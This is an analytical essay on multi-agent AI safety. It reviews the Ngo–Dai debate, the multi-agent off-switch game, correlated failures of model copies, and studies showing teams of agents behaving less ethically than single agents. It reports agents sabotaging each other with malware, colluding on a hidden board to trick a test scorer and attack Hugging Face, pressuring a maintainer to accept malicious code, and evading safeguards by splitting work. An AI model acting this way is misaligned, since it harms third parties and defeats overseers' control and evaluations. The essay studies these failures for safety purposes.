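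Dai disagreed from the start. He thought most kinds of AGI would be unsafe however little agency they had, and that perhaps only a few specific designs would be both feasible and safe, and those might be agentic. He also thought AI could lead to a bad future in many separate ways, and had written a post listing some thirty risk scenarios. For someone who takes that list seriously, reducing agency would address only one risk among many.

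Ngo doubted that there were so many leaks. He thought almost all arguments about the future are bad, and that people should give one moderate weight only after a lot of work has gone into testing it. Most of the arguments on Dai's list hadn't been critically examined in even one blog post. Dai replied that someone who reasoned this way before the nuclear era might have accepted only the best-developed worry, that a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, and concluded that any bomb that couldn't do so was safe to build. He added that he worried less about extinction than about a future in which humanity survives but values like his control only a small part of the universe.

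Ngo and Dai were partly answering different questions. Ngo was asking which of two designs was less dangerous, other things being equal, while Dai was asking whether either would lead to a good future. Ngo's use of "safer" makes sense for his question, but other things may not be equal in a collective. If its members have separate goals because they were trained separately, the separate training that may make the group less agentic also makes it harder to retrain.

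They also disagreed about Dai's (2019) more concrete argument, in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, that AGIs could concentrate power even if they all did what their owner wanted. Companies often become more efficient as they grow, but at some point the cost of coordinating employees outweighs the gain. Much of that cost comes from people having different interests. For instance, managers have to monitor staff, and staff may hide what they know. If every worker were an AGI loyal to the chief executive, nearly all of this cost would disappear and the company could keep growing. Dai saw no reason, on efficiency grounds alone, why copies of one AGI shouldn't run an entire economy. A country that organised itself this way, perhaps under a supreme leader, might outcompete the rest.

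Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that large companies are also hard to run because their plans are too complicated to explain to everyone, and loyalty doesn't fix that. Dai suggested that divisions could operate almost like separate companies, with a chief executive who stepped in only when coordination would be worthwhile. Shah came to agree that conflicts of interest were the larger problem. He still expected existing institutions to keep companies from gaining too much power, and was more worried about governments that their people no longer controlled.

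Ngo raised three objections of his own in the 2020 thread. He expected AGIs to differ so much in intelligence that easier coordination would hardly matter. He also thought people would refuse to hand everything to one AGI without knowing that it was aligned, and that if it was aligned to one person, they would be making that person a dictator. And he didn't see why economic competition would be strong in an age of plenty. Dai didn't reply to these points in the thread.

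The objection about intelligence holds only if one side's AGI is much cleverer than the other's. When rivals have similar models, easier coordination could decide who wins. The objection about dictators is stronger, but it applies mainly to countries that don't already have one. Dai's scenario is a serious problem for the idea that a collective is safer because its members disagree, since loyal copies wouldn't disagree in that way. They could obey their owner perfectly and still give that owner far too much power.

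### Copies with conflicting orders

Dai assumed that copies of one AGI would have the same or nearly the same values, so they could just ask each other for honest information. Anthropic tested what copies do when their instructions conflict. In each episode, researchers started three copies of the same Claude model on separate virtual machines and told each copy to rewrite the same program, on a fourth machine, in a different programming language. None of the copies knew about the others at first. Each episode lasted four hours, and the researchers ran 120 episodes for each model.

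With every model, the agents quickly assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that kept finding and killing rival programs, and released malicious code disguised as another agent's work. One Opus 4.6 agent, which was supposed to use Rust, planned to make its program report that it was written in TypeScript so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring software would leave it alone.

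The models differed much more in how the conflict ended. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes either ended with one agent locking the others out or never ended. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, though these include some episodes in which an agent first won by force and then reversed what it had done. In many of the episodes that ended well, agents apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to intervene. Anthropic concluded that more capable models don't necessarily coordinate better and can use force more quickly.

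In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a tournament to see which language produced the fastest program. In one of them, the Rust agent looked for tests that would seem neutral but that Rust would probably win. The losers accepted the result and gave up their assignments. This was much better than sabotage, but the agents had decided among themselves whose instructions to abandon.

The experiment supports both halves of Ngo's claim. Conflicting goals kept the group from getting its work done and led to malware that nobody had asked for. A single agent doing the same job would have had no rivals to attack. The results also show that copies don't automatically act as one, since their shared training did not stop them from fighting over a few lines of instructions.

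This is still quite different from the danger Ngo had in mind. The agents' goals came from prompts and concerned one program, so the experiment provides no evidence about a lasting drive for resources. The researchers also made the goals incompatible and gave the agents enough access to lock each other out, though they based the setup on behaviour they had seen in real use. All the agents were Claude models, and Anthropic expects agents' behaviour to vary more outside the laboratory. It's also unclear how reassuring the truces should be, because agents that make peace quickly do less damage to each other's work, but the same skill would help misaligned agents combine against people.

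### Agents made of agents

Ngo later came to doubt that a single agent is as unified as the comparison with a collective suggests. After leaving OpenAI, he began work on a "scale-free" theory of agency, which he outlined in 2025. The theory is meant to apply equally to parts of a mind, whole people, companies and countries. It treats every agent as a coalition of smaller agents that cooperate and compete, each of which is itself a coalition. In *Richard Ngo*, his mentor profile for the research programme MATS, he writes that existing frameworks poorly describe how agents model, merge with and threaten one another.

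The standard framework is expected utility theory. It assigns a number, called a utility, to each outcome, and an ideal agent chooses the action with the highest utility on average. If two such agents merge, a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi implies, under reasonable-looking assumptions, that the new agent should maximise a weighted average of their utilities. Ngo used cake to show what is wrong with this. Say Alice and Bob have 10 cakes to divide, and each cares only about how many they get. If Alice gets a cakes and the merged agent gives her utility a weight of w, its own utility is:

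U = w·a + (1 − w)·(10 − a) = 10(1 − w) + (2w − 1)·a

When w is more than 1/2, every extra cake for Alice increases U, so she gets all 10. When w is less than 1/2, Bob gets them all. At 1/2, the merged agent doesn't care who gets the cakes, so no weight makes it prefer an equal split. Alice and Bob could toss a coin to decide who gets everything, but the loser would then have a strong reason to break the agreement.

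Ngo instead proposes that the members agree on a way of making decisions in which each member does best by following the rules honestly. In the simplest example, one person cuts the cake and the other chooses a piece. In a more complex agent, the parts might bet on their predictions, bid for the right to carry out a plan, and vote on which values to pursue.

Some commenters defended the standard theory. One pointed out that if Alice and Bob care only about the average number of cakes, both should accept a deal that gives everything to whoever is cheaper to supply. Ngo answered that this would reward them for lying about the costs, and that whoever ended up with nothing would want to leave. Another commenter argued that two AIs would always do better by merging into one agent that maximises a single utility function. Ngo replied that agents who don't trust each other will want to keep some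 power even at some loss of efficiency, just as countries accept some inefficiency from democratic competition. A commenter suggested that two AIs could solve the trust problem by jointly supervising the construction of a successor and handing over their resources to it. Ngo thought this would work only if their goals were written explicitly in their code, which isn't the case for a neural network that nobody can interpret.

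This changes the argument he made in 2020. He had expected different goals to make a collective less agentic, but if every agent contains conflicting goals, a single AGI has them too. How agentic either one is then depends on how well its parts settle their conflicts. A collective with good procedures could pursue a plan effectively even though its members want different things, so there is less reason to expect it to be safer than a single AGI. The theory also casts doubt on one route to a unified takeover. Dai's *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* begins with his earlier suggestion that different AGIs could coordinate easily by merging their utility functions. If Ngo is right, merging would be hard, and each AGI would probably insist on keeping some power of its own.

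Ngo described the theory as vague and tentative. He hopes researchers will eventually be able to find the smaller agents inside a neural network and monitor them for signs of lying. One commenter expected current networks to be too messy for that. If so, the theory may be easier to test on a team of AIs, where researchers can at least see who the members are.

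## Is it enough to align each member?

Checking each member of a team separately is enough only if a team of well-behaved members also behaves well. Ngo addressed this question in his January 2021 post *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety*, which distinguishes eight arguments about how having many AGIs changes the danger.

Ngo claims that training AIs together is one of the most likely ways to build AGI, because rivals of similar ability keep setting each other challenges of about the right difficulty. He repeats his earlier argument that it is also one of the most dangerous, because AIs may learn deception and a desire for power by competing, and choosing a safe reward may not prevent this. But he adds that training in groups allows new safety methods, such as teaching AIs to follow a group's norms. Commenters added that human evolution produced honesty as well as deception, though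 one wondered whether AIs trained this way would be honest only with other AIs.

The other four claims concern deployment. When the first AGIs arrive, many other AIs will already be nearly as capable. People will deploy AGIs as collectives. Poor coordination between AGIs is a major source of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster. Conflict between AGIs could also cause large-scale suffering, for example if one carried out a threat.

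Ngo thought all eight claims deserved more study but didn't believe all of them as stated. He supported the claim about collectives. He doubted the one about coordination because he had seen "little compelling explanation" of how interactions among many aligned AIs could cause a catastrophe. That claim came from the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who argued that people might collectively fail to use AI safely even if every AI did what its own user wanted. Critch's example was the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which he blamed on the trading algorithms of competing investors. One commenter thought nuclear near misses were a better example, since AIs loyal to rival states could end up in the same position with more destructive weapons.

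### A thousand copies of a trusted AI

Another commenter objected that the four deployment claims give people who work on AI governance a reason to think about many AIs, but don't require technical alignment researchers to consider more than one. The commenter defined alignment narrowly, as making sure that your own AI isn't working against you. Under that definition, the behavior of other AIs is a separate problem, though possibly a more important one.

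Ngo replied that you could be confident that your AI isn't working against you without being confident about 1,000 copies of it working together. You might also trust an AI in almost every situation and still worry about how it would respond to threats, because whoever makes a threat can choose an extreme one. His post had originally presented the claims as reasons to move beyond a "standard single-AGI safety paradigm", but he rewrote that line after the commenter pointed out that people in AI safety had long discussed worlds with many AGIs. He also said that although he believed the claim about collectives, it shouldn't yet change alignment research much.

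His point about copies may deserve more weight than he gave it. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 instances of a model, and each has a 0.1% chance of misbehaving on any given day. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one misbehaves that day is:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

The developer can therefore expect trouble on 63% of days, nearly always involving only a few instances. The chance that ten or more misbehave on the same day is about one in nine million. Suppose instead that the failures are perfectly correlated, so that whatever sets off one instance sets off all of them. The chance of trouble on a given day falls to 0.1%, but all 1,000 instances then misbehave together. The chance of at least one such day in a year is about 31%. In both cases an average of one instance misbehaves per day, so the developer can't tell from the average which situation they are in.

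Correlated failures also make it less useful for one instance to check another's work. If the worker and the checker each fail one time in a thousand, both fail together one time in a million when their failures are independent, but one time in a thousand when they are perfectly correlated. Anderson therefore recommends using a different model as the monitor, ideally one from a different family.

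Real copies fall between these extremes, because they share a network but work from different text. Anderson describes two ways many copies could go wrong at once. A bad idea could spread from agent to agent through their messages, or many agents could encounter the same harmful trigger in a shared place, such as a company's code repository. One experiment he cites found that spread through messages is easy to prevent for now, though he suspects that realistic spread is hard to simulate. Neither requires a model with a lasting secret goal, so a developer who had ruled out such goals would still have to worry about both.

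### Corrigible alone, incorrigible together

A group can also resist human control even when each member would accept it on its own. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) proved this in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* by extending a standard model of corrigibility. In the original game, an AI that doesn't know how much a person would value an action can take the action, switch itself off, or wait for the person to decide whether it should act. The AI counts as corrigible if it expects waiting to turn out at least as well as the other two options.

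If the person never makes mistakes, waiting is always at least as good, because the person will stop only harmful actions. If the person sometimes gets it wrong, the AI will wait only when it is unsure enough of its own judgement. For an AI whose beliefs follow a bell curve, the condition is:

|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β

μ is the value the AI expects from acting, σ is its uncertainty, and β is how error-prone the person is. When σ and β are both 1, the AI waits if μ is between −0.5 and 0.5.

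Agrawal and colleagues then imagined two AIs that each control one advertising campaign and answer to the same manager. Each AI expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48. Each would wait if it acted alone, because it expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from launching. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget between them 40/60, and its profit is the weighted average of the two campaigns' profits. The table shows the first AI's expected profit, followed by the second's.

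| | Second AI launches | Second AI waits |
|---|---|---|
| First AI launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| First AI waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

If the second AI waits, the first does slightly better by launching. But if the first launches, the second should launch too, because waiting would let the manager run only the first campaign, which the second AI expects to lose money. The only stable outcome is that both launch without asking, although both expect this to turn out worse than if both had waited.

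The result doesn't depend on the tiny margin by which each AI in this example prefers waiting when it is alone. Suppose each expected to gain 0.35 from its own campaign and lose 0.35 from the other's. Both would be comfortably corrigible alone, yet the same formula implies that each would still launch if it expected the other to. The AIs don't have to disagree, either. Suppose two copies each expect 0.4 from their own action, and acting together adds a bonus of 0.15. If one acts, the other's action is worth 0.55, which is above the threshold, so the other will act without waiting.

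Agrawal and colleagues also proved that corrigibility does carry over to groups of any size if the values of the members' actions simply add up. Each AI can then ignore what the others are doing. But developers usually put agents in a team because their work fits together, so this condition will often fail.

The proof is limited as evidence about real AIs because its two AIs choose at the same moment, can't communicate, and don't learn from each other's behaviour. Communication might help them agree to wait, or let them mislead each other. In the model, the AIs can also bypass the manager, so a firm whose software required approval to launch a campaign would not have this particular problem.

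### Teams that lose sight of the harm

Real models can show a similar difference between one agent and a group. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 tasks to single agents and to teams running the same model, mainly Claude Opus 4.1. In ten of the tasks, a consultancy had to write a business plan. The researchers based these ten on cases in which US federal agencies had taken action against companies, including one over discriminatory lending. In the teams, agents with roles such as research director and cost analyst emailed each other to produce the plan.

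The other two tasks involved software. One program had to recommend news articles, and false stories tended to get more views. The other had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

The teams did better on the business goals but worse on ethics. Across the tasks with Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on a seven-point ethics scale. Part of this gap arose because single agents refused more often, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score. Without the refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. For a plan to increase painkiller sales, single agents scored 5.16 and teams 3.42. A language model did the scoring, but people who rated 74 of the plans also found the teams' plans less ethical.

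The transcripts suggest two causes. First, when a manager agent divided up the work, an agent that was asked only for a financial projection didn't consider whom the plan might hurt. Second, when some agents did raise concerns, others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In the news task, one agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked another to approve it. The second agent did so, even though it had written a more balanced algorithm itself. Team structure made little difference across the 90 different consultancy teams tested, which had 3 to 16 agents each. Simply adding reviews didn't close the gap either.

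People can exploit the same weakness on purpose. Anderson describes an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The hackers got past Anthropic's safeguards by using Claude to divide their work into harmless-looking pieces, which other Claude agents then carried out.

Teams scored below single agents on ethics, but a better-aligned model, Opus 4.5, narrowed the gap in some tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap fell from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consultancy tasks and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the sepsis task. It stayed at 0.14 in the news task because single agents and teams became more careful by the same amount. Shen and colleagues found no general gap with two OpenAI models, but one scored poorly on ethics even as a single agent, and the other had trouble sending emails in the right format.

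These models are old for late 2026. The researchers also chose tasks that set profit against ethics, and measured ethics mainly by Anthropic's published principles for Claude. So the study tells us little about how large the gap is in current teams. But it does show that aligned members don't guarantee an aligned team. The results for Opus 4.5 suggest that improving the members can still help a great deal.

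### Two incidents in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal OpenAI test of their hacking ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the main motive as cheating. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their hidden message board.

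In an independent investigation, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, found that about 1,200 agents used the board within a week and 700 joined the attack (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Their most common reason was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. Some agents recruited others to end their own runs just to gather information for the "collective".

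The incident combined the worst features of the two cases in the calculation. With so many agents running, only one had to set up the board, and more than 50 others had posted on it within a few hours. But the group didn't affect every agent the same way. OpenAI describes one that stopped because its task didn't authorise harm to Hugging Face. When another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the agent that had stopped treated this as permission. Others called the attack unethical and left, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

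During the test, OpenAI did not apply the system prompts, automatic reviews of agents' actions or safety classifiers that it uses in its products, and it did not monitor the agents' reasoning. Anderson adds that the models were less likely to refuse hacking tasks. OpenAI later found that adding ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software could reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It also found that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. Ordinary safeguards on each agent might therefore have prevented most of the damage without any special theory of groups.

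The second incident took place in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI. According to Anderson, Claude Mythos 5 pressured the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. Instances in separate runs of the test coordinated through public code repositories and used accounts that other agents had created. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026) reports that the agents had internet access and that their cyber safeguards were off.

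Both incidents may be partly due to how the companies train agents to work in teams. OpenAI believes that the unauthorised communication began when agents applied habits from multi-agent training in settings where they were supposed to work alone. Anderson reports that OpenAI also thinks subagent training played an important role in the agents' deference to one another. An agent that has learned to take tasks from an orchestrator might take them from any agent that gives orders. Anderson thinks Anthropic probably uses similar training, but nobody outside the company has confirmed this. He would find team training a less worrying explanation than the alternative, that the agents had learned to recruit help as a general strategy.

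It is still unclear how much the group changed each agent. Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the OpenAI message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. The board may have corrupted agents that would otherwise have behaved well, or it may mainly have given willing agents better tools and an excuse. This is hard to settle from the records, because Greenblatt's team had about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from one week, although agents had been using such boards in training since May. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) notes that OpenAI could also redact the independent report, which warned that its automated analysis might describe the agents' conduct too charitably.

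Anderson also expects rogue groups to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them. An agent with a big goal needs more help, so it is more likely to recruit others. Its goal may also spread more easily, because it has more reason to seek influence over other agents. And when developers shut some groups down, the most persistent will survive. The Hugging Face incident only partly supports this. The agents rebuilt their message board after OpenAI cleared it, but even with hundreds of members, the group mostly kept trying to cheat on the same test.

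### Preparing members to work in groups

Developers can respond to these failures by changing how they train each member. OpenAI is teaching its models to distrust unauthorised instructions and to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible. But the right balance is hard to find, because agents that defer too readily to others can join an attack, while agents that put their own task first may sabotage one another, as they did in Anthropic's experiment with conflicting goals.

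Another of Anderson's examples comes from Vending Bench Arena, in which AI agents run competing vending-machine businesses. After Anthropic trained Claude on business tasks and on resisting hostile agents, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. When Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared.

These remedies partly support the commenter who disagreed with Ngo in 2021, because they still train a single model. But a developer can't learn from testing one instance whether the training has worked in a group. Anderson looked at system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, and the only tests of groups he found were Vending Bench Arena and some basic tests of group abilities for Anthropic's Opus 5.

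*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) makes a broader case for treating groups as a separate problem. It distinguishes miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal fail to work together, from conflict between agents with different goals and from collusion, in which agents cooperate in ways people don't want. The consultancy agents that ignored their colleagues' warnings come closest to miscoordination, while the message board was a case of collusion. Making agents better at cooperating may reduce miscoordination but also make collusion easier.

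*Distributional AGI Safety* (December 2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, considers networks of narrower agents, which Ngo's definition excludes. One agent might find information, another analyse it and a third write software, so that only the network as a whole has general ability. Testing each member would be even less informative here, since no single agent would have the abilities that make the group dangerous.

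The DeepMind researchers propose keeping such agents in controlled virtual markets, where people can set rules for transactions, audit what the agents do and track their reputations. Rules and audits could also help with a collective of copies. Tracking reputations would probably help less, because 1,000 instances of one model could all build good records while sharing a fault that nothing had yet triggered.
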